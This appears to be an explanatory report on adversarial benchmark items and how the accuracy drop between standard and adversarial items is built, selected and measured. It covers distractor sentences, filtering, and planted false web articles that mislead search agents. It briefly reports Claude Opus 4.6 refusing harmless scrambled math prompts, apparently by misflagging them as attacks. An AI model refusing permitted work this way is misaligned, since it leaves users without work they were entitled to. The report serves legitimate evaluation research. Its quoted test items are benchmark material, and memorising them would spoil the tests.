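# Adversarial and Standard Test Items: What the Accuracy Drop of Strong Models Measures

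## Test items, failure modes and the accuracy drop

Researchers measure what an AI model can do by running it on a benchmark, a fixed set of questions or tasks with a rule for scoring the responses. Most benchmark questions are a sample of the task being tested. Some benchmarks also include adversarial questions, which their makers wrote, altered or picked because models tend to get them wrong. Models usually score lower on these questions, and researchers now treat the size of the difference as a measurement in itself. Benchmark designers take a large difference as a sign that their questions expose real weaknesses, and people who evaluate models take it as a sign that a given model has such a weakness. Both inferences need further evidence.

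### Items, accuracy and the drop

An *item* is one test question or task together with its answer key or scoring rule. The answer key records the correct response: a letter for a multiple-choice question, a number for an arithmetic problem, or a short reference text for an open question that a person or another model will grade. The key is part of the item because a model that answers correctly still loses the point if the key is wrong. *BenchBench* (Zheng, Luo and colleagues, 2026), which has language models write benchmarks and then grades the results, uses a similar definition. Each of its items has a question, a reference answer and metadata, including a tag that marks the item as standard or adversarial.

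*Accuracy* is the share of items that a model answers correctly. In *Large Language Models Can Be Easily Distracted by Irrelevant Context*, Shi, Chen and colleagues (2023) count an answer as correct when it matches the standard solution. The scoring rules also affect the result. In *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries*, Suzgun, Shen and colleagues (2026) tested six chatbots on same-day BBC news in February 2026, and counted a response as wrong if their program still could not read it after three retries. Of the 1,497 errors they classified, 137 were cases where the chatbot had found the right information but garbled the format of its answer.

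A *standard item* is drawn from the task without regard to where models fail. A task, as *What Will it Take to Fix Benchmarking in Natural Language Understanding?* (Bowman and Dahl, 2021) uses the term, is a skill that a model should show in a particular input and output format, and a benchmark tests that skill with a concrete set of data. An *adversarial item* also has a correct answer, but its maker wrote, altered or selected it so that models are likely to get it wrong. A benchmark's adversarial items, scored separately from its standard ones, form its *adversarial subset*.

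A good adversarial item targets a *failure mode*, a describable and repeatable way in which a model goes wrong. Examples include accepting a false premise in a question and using every number in a problem whether or not it matters. "Often wrong about algebra" is not a failure mode, because it names a topic without saying what the model does wrong, and neither is a single mistake that never recurs. Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) wrote each starting question in *Humanity's First Exam*, a Google DeepMind benchmark of elementary questions, around one isolated ability so that a wrong answer would point to a particular cause.

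Zheng and colleagues classify items as adversarial by the intent behind them, regardless of how many steps a solution needs, so an adversarial item can be shallow but tricky and a standard item can require long reasoning. However, their instructions to the item-writing models describe adversarial questions more loosely, as "harder / edge-case but still precise and unambiguous". A model could follow these instructions by writing a question that is merely hard.

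The *accuracy drop* is a subtraction, made for one model at a time:

accuracy drop = accuracy on standard items − accuracy on adversarial items

A model that gets 95% of the standard items and 70% of the adversarial ones right has an accuracy drop of 25 percentage points. The drop is most informative for a *strong model*, one that scores high on the standard items, because its accuracy has room to fall.

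### A matched pair

Take a price problem that needs one step:

> Pencils cost 3 dollars each. Sam buys 4 pencils. How much does Sam pay?

The key is 12. Now add a number that has no bearing on the price:

> Pencils cost 3 dollars each. Sam buys 4 pencils, and 2 of them are a bit shorter than the rest. How much does Sam pay?

The key is still 12, because short pencils cost 3 dollars like the others. These two items form a *matched pair*, meaning they differ only in the feature meant to cause failure. A correct response to the second item multiplies 4 by 3 and ignores the 2. A trapped response uses the 2, for instance by subtracting the short pencils first, and gets (4 − 2) × 3 = 6. An answer of 13 would also be wrong, but it looks like a multiplication slip, which could also happen on the first item. Accuracy counts both 6 and 13 as wrong, so only the response itself shows whether the model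 fell into the trap.

Such pairs can be modeled on the data set published by Shi and colleagues. They took 100 problems from GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems, and added one irrelevant sentence to each in many variations, checking by hand that the solution stayed the same. In one problem, Jessica is six years older than Claire, who will be 20 in two years, and the question is Jessica's age. The added sentence is about the age of Claire's father twenty years ago and doesn't change the answer, 24. Of the original problems that the models could solve with basic prompting, they solved no more than 18% consistently across all the added sentences.

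*GSM-Symbolic* (Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues, 2024) made the trap more tempting by adding details that seem to belong to the calculation. In its best-known example, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, "but five of them were a bit smaller than average". The total is 44 + 58 + 88 = 190. OpenAI's o1-mini and Meta's Llama3-8B both subtracted the five small kiwis and answered 185. Both models did the arithmetic correctly, but they were wrong to subtract.

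Qu and Gomes (2026), in *A Four-Stage Decomposition of Word-Problem Solving and Mechanistic Fragility*, found an internal counterpart to this in Llama-3.3-70B, an open model whose computations they could inspect. They divide the model's work on a word problem into four stages. On the pencil problem, the model would first remove the story (leaving some number of things at some price each), then choose a plan (number times price), then fill in 4 and 3, and then compute 12. Qu and Gomes traced the errors caused by an irrelevant clause to the planning stage. A trapped answer of 6 fits that account well, because the plan would gain an unneeded subtraction and the later stages would carry it out correctly.

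In *BanglaMATH* (2025), a set of school problems in Bangla, adding two irrelevant details lowered the accuracy of two other models, Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek V3, by about 20%. All the models named here are older than today's strongest, so the pencil problem illustrates what a trap is but is little evidence of how a current model would answer it. Shi and colleagues cite psychological studies in which irrelevant information also lowered the accuracy of some children and even some adults.

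Real pairs seldom fit the definition exactly. The second pencil problem is also longer than the first and contains one more number, and either difference might lower a model's accuracy regardless of what the clause says. Qu and Gomes therefore built a third version of their items, which replaces the distracting clause with a neutral description of the same length containing the same numbers.

### Test items and attacks

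Researchers also use the word "adversarial" for attacks, such as a prompt written to make a model give instructions for a weapon. Sung, Gor and colleagues (2024), in *Is your benchmark truly adversarial?*, note that adversarial data sets may contain examples that lead models to harmful, unsafe or merely incorrect responses. The subject here is only incorrect responses to items with a right answer. An attack has no answer key. It succeeds when the model produces output that its developer has forbidden, so a refusal counts in the model's favour, whereas a refusal on a test item normally scores as a wrong answer.

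Some items look like attacks but still count as tests. Suzgun and colleagues altered one fact in real news stories and based questions on the altered versions. One question asks what percentage of the policies in Project 2025 the White House has begun or completed "according to the Heritage Foundation". The underlying article gives a figure of 53% but attributes it to the Center for Progressive Reform. A model that is misled picks 53%, which is among the options, but the correct answer is the last option, "insufficient information to answer". Although the question is misleading, it has a single defensible answer that anyone with the article can check.

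Sung and colleagues call a question adversarial only if skilled people consistently answer it correctly and models do not. This excludes questions that everybody misses because the wording is ambiguous. Applying this definition requires data on human test-takers, which many benchmarks lack. Suzgun and colleagues could not collect any because they were working under time pressure with each day's news. This report uses the term more broadly, for any item that has a correct answer and was designed to trigger model errors, and treats human performance as a separate measurement.

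### Two uses of one number

The first use of the accuracy drop is to grade the test items. Zheng and colleagues had language models write sets of standard and adversarial questions, then gave both sets to a panel made up of those models and others. They graded the design of each model's adversarial questions by the accuracy drop among the strong panel members, with a bigger drop earning a better grade. On the Chinese-language questions about what people believe and intend, Qwen3-Next's adversarial items lowered the strong models' accuracy by 62.1 percentage points.

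For this grade, Zheng and colleagues require adversarial items to pass a filter for ambiguity and wrong keys, and the remaining items should still separate better models from worse ones. Across all subjects, the filter and related checks removed 14.1% of Qwen3-Next's items, the highest share among the six regular item-writing models, against 3.5% for gpt-5-mini. The discarded items do not count toward the accuracy drop. But if a model writes many faulty items, the filter probably missed some of them, and those would raise the model's grade.

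The second use is to grade the model. Suzgun and colleagues compared four leading chatbots on ordinary questions about US and Canadian news and on questions with a planted falsehood. Accuracy on the ordinary questions was 88% to 96%. On the altered ones, it fell to 70% for Grok 4 and 19% for GPT-5. Suzgun and colleagues interpret these results as evidence that the chatbots are vulnerable to false premises, some far more than others. *The Synthetic Web* (2026) likewise uses a similar table to grade models that act as agents on the web, where GPT-5's accuracy fell from 65.1% to 18.2%.

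Using the accuracy drop to evaluate the test items requires assuming that the models have the weakness in question, while using it to evaluate the models requires assuming that the items test that weakness. The drop alone cannot justify both assumptions, and a batch of wrong answer keys could produce the same drop even if both were false.

The later history of GSM-Symbolic shows that this is a practical worry. Besides adding irrelevant clauses, Mirzadeh and colleagues had rewritten 100 GSM8K problems with new names and numbers. They found that models did worse on the new versions and took this as a sign that the models do not truly reason. In *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026) reran 20 of the same models, and only 8 showed a change in accuracy larger than chance would readily explain. The new versions also contained larger numbers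 than the originals, and allowing for that removed the effect in half of those 8. The re-analysis does not cover the items with irrelevant clauses, where accuracy fell much more, but it shows that a difference in accuracy can come from something nobody meant to vary. Separating the two uses takes evidence beyond the drop, such as the wrong answers themselves and controls on the items.

### Why test makers turned to adversarial items

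The main motive for adversarial items was that existing benchmarks had become too easy for strong models. Bowman and Dahl describe how models approached or passed human scores on all nine tasks of GLUE, a standard test of language understanding. When the organisers of its successor, SuperGLUE, asked for new tasks in 2019, they had to reject most submissions because BERT, a language model, already matched or beat a majority vote of human workers on them. Two years later, models had effectively solved the eight tasks that had been hard for BERT. Comparing models also takes more items when scores are near the ceiling. Going from 98% to 98.1% removes the same share of a model's errors as going from 80% to 81%, but detecting it reliably takes about a hundred times as many items. Adversarial items can separate models with fewer questions. The gap between the best and worst chatbots was 8 points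 on Suzgun and colleagues' ordinary news questions and 51 points on the altered ones.

In *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026) call a benchmark saturated when its scores no longer reliably separate the top models and those models are close to the highest observed level. They compare the gap between the first and fifth model with the statistical uncertainty of that gap, and find high or very high saturation in 29 of 60 benchmarks. The exact count deserves some caution because it rests on a deliberately generous estimate of the uncertainty. With the ordinary estimate, only 18.3% of the benchmarks stayed in the same category, although their ranking changed little. Akhtar and colleagues suggest adversarial collection of new items as one remedy, but note that saturation can be good news if the benchmark was sound and the models have in fact mastered the task.

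Developers have stopped reporting results on some older tests. *Benchmark-Based Comparative Assessment of Publicly Benchmarked Indian Foundation Models* (2026) finds that several models score above 90 on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, and that the reports for GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 5 give no MMLU score, though developers may leave a test out for reasons other than high scores. Models can soon score near the maximum even on a benchmark built around failures. Kelly and colleagues kept an elementary question only if at least one of five recent models got it wrong at least once in four attempts, yet the top five models still reach 96% to 98% on a single attempt at the finished benchmark. To distinguish between these models, Kelly and colleagues had to require correct answers on all four attempts at each of four related questions, which lowers the average to 85.8%.

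Bowman and Dahl argue that items current models get wrong are neither necessary nor sufficient for a useful benchmark. Choosing items because a model fails them can leave out skills that the task requires and the model already has, so the lower scores may be a poor measure of how well any model performs the task as a whole.

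## How adversarial items are made and selected

Bowman and Dahl's warning applies to some adversarial items more than others, depending on how the items were made or selected. A maker can alter existing items, hire people to write new ones while a model answers them, run a program that removes the easy items from a data set, or write items from a list of known model mistakes. Some of these methods start from a particular failure mode, while others collect errors regardless of cause. The methods also differ in the standard items they leave for comparison, and some benchmarks leave none.

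### Altering existing items

One way to make adversarial items is to take a benchmark with trusted answer keys and change each item in a way that should leave the key correct. The unaltered items serve as the standard set, so every adversarial item is paired with its original. Shi and colleagues did this by adding irrelevant sentences to school problems.

An early example is *Adversarial Examples for Evaluating Reading Comprehension Systems* (Jia and Liang, 2017). It used SQuAD, a set of 107,785 questions about Wikipedia paragraphs in which each answer is a stretch of text from the paragraph. The best system at the time scored 84.7 on SQuAD, and people scored 91.2. Jia and Liang suspected that such systems often just picked out a sentence that shared words with the question, so they added to the end of each paragraph a sentence that resembled the question but didn't answer it. One paragraph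 mentions that John Elway won Super Bowl XXXIII at the age of 38, and the question asks which quarterback was 38 in that game. A leading system answered correctly from the original paragraph but answered "Jeff Dean" after this sentence was added: "Quarterback Jeff Dean had jersey number 37 in Champ Bowl XXXIV."

A program drafted these sentences. Given the question "What ABC division handles domestic television distribution?", it replaced some words with opposites or closely related words, changing "ABC" to "NBC" and "domestic" to "foreign". It then took a fake answer of the right grammatical type, "Central Park", from a prepared list. About 50 hand-written rules combined the altered question and the fake answer into a statement: "The NBC division of Central Park handles foreign television distribution." Five crowd workers each corrected the sentence, and three others removed any version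 that was still ungrammatical or conflicted with the true answer.

Jia and Liang measured performance by F1, a score that gives partial credit when a response overlaps with the answer key. In their main test, they tried each of up to five approved sentences on the model being tested and kept the one that led to the worst answer. The average score of 16 models fell from 75.4 to 36.4. In a milder test, they added one approved sentence at random, and the same models averaged 46.6. About a quarter of the fall in the main test therefore came from picking the worst sentence, so the milder test better measures the effect of a misleading sentence.

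They also had a program search for any ten words, grammatical or not, that would make a model answer wrongly. It found strings of gibberish that reused many of the question's words. With these strings in the paragraph, four models averaged 6.7. The drop is much larger, but it is harder to say what the models were doing wrong.

Researchers now apply the same method to much harder problems. Golikov, Opryshko and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Reasoning Benchmark*, started from AIME 2024, a mathematics contest for strong American high-school students, and altered its problems in 14 ways. None of the alterations changes the numbers, the logic or the answer:

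- Three substitute words. They insert "not not" before numbers and adjectives, swap words for their opposites and supply a glossary, or wrap terms in meaningless labels.
- Three reverse the order of the sentences, of the words, or of the letters within each word.
- Four arrange the text in a grid, for example in a "snake" that runs down one column and up the next.
- Three interleave the problem with a second one, by line, by word or by single character, and the model has to solve only one of the two.
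- One leaves the problem alone but puts other solved problems in front of it, enough to fill three quarters of the text that the model can take in at once.

When the text is scrambled, the prompt gives the scrambling rule and instructs the model to recover the original problem before solving it. Golikov and colleagues wrote a script for each rule to confirm that the original could be recovered exactly. They also removed stray formatting from both the altered and unaltered problems, so this cleaning cannot explain a difference between them.

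Average accuracy fell by 7% for GPT-5.4 and 10% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, two leading proprietary models. It fell much more for open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. The drop was 47% for Qwen3-30B and 55% for Nemotron-7B, and some open-weight models solved no problems when the alteration split words into single characters. On problems written around the edge of a rectangle, Nemotron-7B produced an average of 27,000 tokens (word fragments) per attempt and got none right. The limit was 32,000 tokens, so it probably reached the limit on many attempts.

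Claude Opus 4.6's accuracy dropped by an average of 41.7%, mostly because it refused to process the scrambled prompts. Golikov and colleagues suspect that its safety filters wrongly flagged these prompts as attacks. A refusal scores the same as a failed solution, so this drop is a poor measure of the model's mathematical ability.

Golikov and colleagues interpret the drops in the open-weight models as a sign that their reasoning relies too heavily on normally formatted text. However, a model must unscramble each problem before it can do the mathematics. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 98% of the problems when the text snaked horizontally through the grid and 65% when it snaked vertically. The mathematics was identical, so the 33-point difference must come from reading the grid. To test reasoning without scrambling, Golikov and colleagues put several ordinary problems in one prompt and scored only the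 last. Claude Opus 4.6 and all the open-weight models lost accuracy there too, while GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro maintained theirs. This is good evidence that earlier work in a prompt can interfere with later work, which is a different weakness from trouble with unusual formatting.

### Writing against a live model

People can also write new items while a model answers them, and keep the ones it gets wrong. The model whose errors determine which items are kept is called the *adversary model*. *Adversarial NLI* (Nie, Williams and colleagues, 2019) used this method to build a large data set for natural language inference, the task of deciding whether a passage makes a statement definitely correct, definitely incorrect or neither.

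A paid online worker received a passage and one of the three labels, and had to write a statement that fit the label but that the model would label differently. The worker saw the model's prediction immediately. If the model was right, the worker tried again, up to five times in the first round and ten in later rounds. If the model was wrong, the worker explained why it might have made the mistake, and two other people checked the label. A third person settled disagreements, and Nie and colleagues discarded any item whose label remained in dispute.

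One passage explains that melee weapons, unlike ranged weapons, are for hand-to-hand combat. The worker wrote "Melee weapons are good for ranged and hand-to-hand combat", which is definitely incorrect, but the model labeled it definitely correct. One checker thought it was neither definitely correct nor definitely incorrect, so the item needed a third opinion.

After each round, Nie and colleagues trained stronger models on the new items and used them as the next adversary. They used BERT in round 1. In rounds 2 and 3, they used several versions of its successor, RoBERTa, and picked one at random each turn so that workers could not exploit the quirks of a single model. In round 3, they also added passages from news, fiction, speeches and how-to guides to the Wikipedia text used earlier. Fooling the model became harder after round 1. The share of statements that produced a confirmed error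 fell from 18.3% in round 1 to 8.1% in round 2 and 8.6% in round 3, and the average number of tries rose from 3.4 to 6.4.

In rounds 2 and 3, the model disagreed with the worker on about 17% of statements, but human checkers confirmed only about half of these as model errors. Without this check, a benchmark would contain many items whose answer keys other people do not accept.

Nie and colleagues built the test sets entirely from confirmed model errors, so BERT scored 0% on round 1 by design, even though it scored 91.3% on SNLI, an older standard test of the same task. Such a drop results from the selection rule and does not measure BERT's weakness.

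Adversarial NLI also has no well-matched standard set. The passages in SNLI, the obvious choice, are short image captions, while those in Adversarial NLI run to several sentences, so a model might do worse on the newer set just because there is more to read. The statements that failed to fool the model would have made a better comparison, since the same workers wrote them about the same passages, but Nie and colleagues put them in the training data without checking their labels.

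The workers had no particular failure mode to aim for. They earned a bonus for any confirmed error, whether it involved an idiom, a pronoun or a fact about the world. Nie and colleagues have the workers' guesses about why each item fooled the model, and a linguist later sorted items by the kind of inference they require. Researchers can use this information to look for failure modes among the errors, but finding one afterwards is weaker evidence than predicting it first and then finding it.

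*SealQA* (Pham, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) used a similar method but gave its writers more direction. It contains factual questions for models that can search the web. The writers chose questions for which a search returns conflicting or unhelpful pages, and revised each one until several models repeatedly failed it. Six researchers worked on the dataset for eight months. Each question needed a single clear answer, a web page supporting that answer, and approval from at least two reviewers and an expert. The writers also recorded the kind of bad search results to expect for each question and the difficulties it involves, such as telling similar people or events apart, tracking how something changed over time or rejecting a false premise.

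To select the main set, Seal-0, Pham and colleagues then ran each question 10 to 15 times on GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, the smaller versions of both, and Llama-4-Scout, with and without web access. They kept the 111 questions that none of these models ever answered correctly. Seal-Hard, a set of 254 questions, contains these and other difficult questions that did not meet this rule.

GPT-4.1 scores zero on Seal-0 because the set includes only questions it failed, so results from models not used in the selection are more informative. OpenAI's o3 answered 14.4% correctly with search. GPT-5 reached 43.2%, but Pham and colleagues tested it after publishing the questions and could not rule out that it had seen the answers. At three increasing levels of reasoning effort, o3 scored 11.7%, 17.1% and 14.4%, a spread of only about six questions.

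SealQA has no standard items either. The closest substitute is the 143 questions in Seal-Hard that are not in Seal-0. Subtracting the Seal-0 results from the Seal-Hard results gives GPT-5 an accuracy of about 80% on those questions, so the Seal-0 questions were still much harder for it. But the writers designed both groups to be difficult, and the difference between them comes from the selection rule.

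There is some direct evidence that poor search results cause errors. DeepSeek-R1 answered 22.4% of Seal-Hard correctly without search results, but only 11.0% when Pham and colleagues put Google results into its prompt, so the added pages must have hurt. But GPT-4.1 improved from 15.0% to 20.5% with its built-in search. When Pham and colleagues supplied only documents that supported the correct answer, GPT-4.1 still got no more than 48.0% right, so much of the difficulty must lie in working out the answer from a good source. The questions are also hard for people. Five researchers with free use of Google averaged 38.8% on a sample of 50.

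### Filtering a data set automatically

This method selects adversarial items from a large existing data set, so nobody has to write them. A program removes the items that are easy to predict, on the theory that many of them contain a shortcut. SNLI has such shortcuts. In *Adversarial Filters of Dataset Biases*, Le Bras, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2020) trained RoBERTa on the statements alone, without the passages they were supposed to follow from or contradict. It still chose the right label 72.0% of the time, compared with about a third for guessing, so the wording of a statement evidently often gives away its label.

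The best-known filter is AFLite, short for Lightweight Adversarial Filtering. Sakaguchi and colleagues devised it for *WinoGrande* (2019), a set of commonsense fill-in-the-blank sentences, and Le Bras and colleagues later tested it more widely. It works as follows:

1. *Embed the items.* The makers train a language model on a small part of the data and discard that part. They then use the model to convert every remaining item into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its text.
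2. *Train many weak classifiers.* The program picks a random portion of the items and trains a simple classifier, usually a linear one, to predict the answer from the embedding. The classifier then predicts the answers to the items left out of its training. The program repeats this with many random splits.
3. *Score predictability.* Each item's score is the share of these predictions that were correct.
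4. *Remove the most predictable items.* The program deletes the items with the highest scores, up to a fixed number, as long as their scores reach a chosen threshold.
5. *Repeat.* The program returns to step 2 with the remaining items. It stops when too few of them reach the threshold or when the data set has shrunk to its minimum size.

In symbols, the score of an item *i* is

predictability(*i*) = correct predictions for *i* when left out ÷ all predictions for *i* when left out

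Suppose 40 of the classifiers predict the label of an item they were not trained on, and 34 get it right. The item's score is 34 ÷ 40 = 0.85. If the threshold is 0.75, the item is a candidate for removal because its score is higher.

The repetition matters because removing some items changes what the classifiers can learn from the rest. Le Bras and colleagues compared AFLite with a simpler filter that used one model and made all its removals in a single pass. RoBERTa scored 92.6% on the full SNLI data set, 72.1% after the simple filter, and 62.6% after AFLite. Both filters left the same number of items.

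The items that remain after filtering form the adversarial set, and the unfiltered data can serve as the standard set. *A Review of Winograd Schema Challenge Datasets and Approaches* (2020) reports that WinoGrande's makers used a threshold of 75%, kept 12,282 items, and also released an unfiltered set of 40,938. *WinoWhat* (2025) gives the original WinoGrande accuracies as 94% for people and 79.1% for the best model, at a time when models already scored over 90% on the older test that WinoGrande imitates. GPT-4 later reached 87.5% on WinoGrande.

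Filtering can break up matched pairs. Workers wrote the WinoGrande sentences as twins that differ in a word or two and have opposite answers. A pair of this type is "The trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because the _ is too big" and the same sentence ending in "small". AFLite scores each sentence separately and often removes only one of a pair. *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge* (2022) points out that slightly more than half of the filtered questions have no twin, so they no longer allow the comparison that made the original format useful.

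There is good evidence that AFLite removes shortcuts. When Le Bras and colleagues planted a shortcut in 75% of a small made-up data set, the filter removed most of the items containing it. On SNLI, the accuracy of the model that saw only the statements fell from 72.0% to 48.5% after filtering. On HANS, a separate test designed to catch models that rely on word overlap, models trained on the filtered SNLI data also did better than models trained on the full set.

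An item that classifiers predict correctly may be easy rather than flawed. Human accuracy on SNLI fell from 88.1% to 77.8% after filtering with AFLite, and Le Bras and colleagues acknowledge that the filter may have discarded easy examples along with flawed ones. AFLite cannot distinguish them because it relies only on whether the classifiers were right.

The 30-point drop for RoBERTa also differs from the usual accuracy drop, which compares one model on two sets of items. Le Bras and colleagues trained a separate copy of RoBERTa on each version of the data, so the copy tested on filtered items had also learned from filtered items. The smaller training set explains little of the drop, since a copy trained on a random sample of the same size still scored 88.3%. *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair* (2021) adapts AFLite so that classifiers trained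 on one data set score the items of a separate test set. Because this method filters only the test items, researchers can run the same model on the full and filtered versions.

### Writing from a list of known failures

A maker can start from mistakes that users have already noticed instead of searching for errors. For Humanity's First Exam, released in November 2026, Kelly and colleagues collected popular posts from X and Reddit that showed new models failing at elementary tasks. The posts covered logic, visual perception, counting and simple arithmetic, following constraints, and false premises. They expanded the posts into 500 trial questions and found that one question often mixed several skills, so they divided these areas into 23 narrow abilities and wrote new questions, called seeds, for each one.

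Each seed had to cause at least one error across a panel of five models: Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro and its smaller Flash-Lite version, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 and Sonnet 4.6, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5. Each model made four attempts, so one wrong answer in 20 was enough. This rule is far looser than Seal-0's, which excluded a question after a single correct answer. If every attempt had an independent 3% chance of being wrong, a question would pass the panel about 46% of the time, so passing is weak evidence that a question exposes a repeatable failure.

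The seed also needed three tags from reviewers. *Simplicity* means the task and the failure are easy to explain. *Relatability* means a person can solve the task with common sense or perception and no special knowledge. *Shock value* means the failure looks absurd for an otherwise very capable model. The simplicity tag is useful because a reviewer can hardly award it without being able to describe the failure. Shock value depends more on how a mistake looks than on how often it occurs or how much harm it does.

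321 seeds passed. The finished exam has 544 prompts in 136 families of four, covering 20 of the abilities. Each family contains a seed and three variations that change the wording, objects or layout (Faisal, 2026, *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*). In one prompt, the model sees a picture of coffee mugs and must count those in front that have no steam rising from them. Images appear in 79 of the families (Rojas, 2026, *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability*). Only 112 of the prompts are public, which limits contamination but prevents outsiders from checking the other 432.

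Kelly and colleagues tested 18 models. The strictest score requires a correct answer to every prompt in a family on every attempt. On that score, the top five models averaged 85.8%, with a range of 80.5% to 92.4%.

That is higher than random slips would produce, though lower than their 96% to 98% on single attempts. A model that is right 97% of the time, with independent errors, would answer correctly 16 times in a row only about 61% of the time. The errors must be concentrated in certain families that the models repeatedly get wrong. This concentration fits the idea of a failure mode better than the seed rule does. Across all 18 models, mistakes in visual perception account for 73% of wrong answers. Rojas reports that 31% of wrong answers involve misjudging a position, direction or path in an image and 23% involve miscounting objects.

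Humanity's First Exam has no standard items, so it cannot produce an accuracy drop. Kelly and colleagues report a "reliability gap" between a lenient score, which gives credit for success within four attempts, and the strict score. The gap ranges from 7.6 points for the best model to 80.1 for the worst. Both scores come from the same prompts, and the gap measures consistency. To calculate an accuracy drop, someone would have to write comparable questions on the same abilities without selecting the ones that models fail.

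Future versions may contain more items collected because models got them wrong. A public competition, open through December 15, 2026, offers $50,000 in prizes for everyday questions that current models answer incorrectly.

### Intended failures and collected errors

An item encodes a failure mode if its maker can describe, before running any model, what a model with that weakness will do wrong. Jia and Liang could predict the exact wrong answer because their program wrote it into the added sentence. If that answer is "Central Park" and a model gives it, this is strong evidence that the sentence misled the model. Kelly and colleagues could predict that a model would miscount the mugs, but not what number it would give. AFLite's makers had a general theory about shortcuts but no prediction for any particular item. SealQA is in between, because its writers planned for misleading search results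 and then kept the questions that the models got wrong.

| Benchmark or method | What the makers kept | Standard items for comparison | Intended failure mode or collected errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Added sentences (Jia and Liang) | Altered questions whose answer stayed the same | The same questions without the added sentence | Intended: mistaking a similar sentence for the answer |
| Robust Reasoning Benchmark (Golikov and colleagues) | All altered problems | The same problems in normal text | Intended: failing when familiar problems have unusual formatting, though unscrambling is an extra task |
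| Adversarial NLI (Nie and colleagues) | Statements that fooled the model and passed human checks | None from the same source; older tests such as SNLI | Collected errors, sorted by type afterwards |
| SealQA (Pham and colleagues) | For Seal-0, questions that five models never answered correctly | None; the rest of Seal-Hard is a rough substitute | Both: planned around poor search results, then selected by errors |
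| AFLite (Le Bras and colleagues) | Items that weak classifiers could not easily predict | The unfiltered data set | Neither for any single item: removes predictable items without naming a failure |
| Humanity's First Exam (Kelly and colleagues) | Families built from seeds with at least one panel error and all three tags | None | Intended: failure of one narrow ability, with a loose check for errors |

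## How the accuracy drop is calculated, and why strong models are used

Researchers calculate the accuracy drop by subtracting a model's adversarial accuracy from its standard accuracy. They also express it as a share of the standard accuracy or as a change in odds, and on multiple-choice tests they may first correct for lucky guesses. Which of two models has the larger drop can depend on the method.

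### One false article in the search results

*Synthetic Web* (Shah and Ozgur, 2026) tested whether a single false article could mislead models that search the web. Shah and Ozgur used GPT-5 to generate four small internets, with a total of 15,476 articles on 77 websites. The people, laws and companies in the articles don't exist, so a model can't answer questions about them from memory. They also removed any question that GPT-5 answered correctly without searching in at least two of four tries, which left 587 questions.

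The models could search for up to 100 rounds and open any article in full. Each search returned ten results, which were ranked only by relevance in the standard condition. For the adversarial condition, Shah and Ozgur wrote one false article for each question and put it first in the results of the model's first search. The true articles were still available. The standard and adversarial versions of each question therefore form a matched pair.

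One question asks for the maximum fine per violation under an invented law on AI agents. At least four articles give the correct figure, $2.5 million. One false article gives the fine as $8.7 million, cites a made-up study and dismisses $2.5 million as a common mistake. GPT-4o searched once, read the false article and answered $8.7 million with 90% confidence. GPT-5 sometimes read five or six articles, including true ones, and still gave the false figure.

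Six OpenAI models, all now at least a year old, answered every question ten times in each condition, for a total of 5,870 attempts per model in each condition. The drops below use the rounded accuracies.

| Model | Standard accuracy | Accuracy with the false article | Drop in points | Relative drop | Difference in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 65.1% | 18.2% | 46.9 | 72% | 2.13 |
| o3 | 48.4% | 16.7% | 31.7 | 65% | 1.54 |
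| o1 | 39.0% | 8.4% | 30.6 | 78% | 1.94 |
| GPT-4o | 27.2% | 3.8% | 23.4 | 86% | 2.25 |
| o4-mini | 0.3% | 0.0% | 0.3 | 100% | undefined |
| o1-mini | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0 | undefined | undefined |

Shah and Ozgur also gave people 50 questions from one of the four worlds. The participants used the same search tool and did not know which condition they were in. They scored 98% in the standard condition and 93% in the adversarial one, so the questions are answerable despite the false article. These figures are approximate at best, since each question was marked right or wrong and 93% of 50 is 46.5.

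### Points, proportions and odds

Write S for the accuracy on standard items and A for the accuracy on adversarial items, both as fractions. The three measures in the table are:

drop in percentage points = 100 × (S − A)

relative drop = (S − A) ÷ S

difference in log-odds = ln(S ÷ (1 − S)) − ln(A ÷ (1 − A))

GPT-5's accuracy fell by 46.9 points (65.1 − 18.2), twice as much as GPT-4o's, which fell by 23.4 points (27.2 − 3.8). But GPT-4o started from a much lower accuracy, so its relative drop was larger, at 86% (23.4 ÷ 27.2) compared with 72% (46.9 ÷ 65.1) for GPT-5.

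The odds are the number of right answers for each wrong one. GPT-5's odds fell from 65.1 ÷ 34.9 = 1.87 to 18.2 ÷ 81.8 = 0.22, a factor of about 8.4, and the natural logarithm of 8.4 is 2.13. GPT-4o's odds fell from 0.37 to 0.04, a factor of about 9.5, which gives 2.25. The difference of 0.12 is too small to mean much, because its standard error would be about 0.09 even if all 5,870 attempts were independent.

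The drop in percentage points measures how many correct answers a model loses, so it is the right measure for someone who cares how many more errors a false article will cause. But a fall from 95% to 85% counts the same as a fall from 15% to 5%, although the second model has lost most of its correct answers.

*Too Big to Fool* (2024) argues for the relative drop as follows. If one model falls from 80% to 75% and another from 60% to 55%, both lose 5 points, but the relative drops are 6.25% and 8.33%, so the weaker model seems more affected. But this argument depends on counting right answers. The stronger model's errors rose from 20% to 25%, an increase of a quarter, while the weaker model's rose from 40% to 45%, an increase of an eighth. The stronger model is more affected by that measure, and also by the difference in log-odds (0.29 against 0.20). The relative drop makes most sense when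 a trap makes a model miss a certain share of the items it would otherwise get right and never helps it.

Ackerman, Rabinovich and colleagues (2024), in *A Novel Metric for Measuring the Robustness of Large Language Models*, point out two other faults in the relative drop. It is lopsided, since a fall from 80% to 10% is a drop of 87.5% but a rise from 10% to 80% is a "drop" of −700%. It is also undefined when the standard accuracy is zero, and leaving out such cases can bias an average. They recommend Cohen's *h*, an older statistical measure that is symmetric and works at 0% and 100%:

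*h* = 2 × arcsin(√S) − 2 × arcsin(√A)

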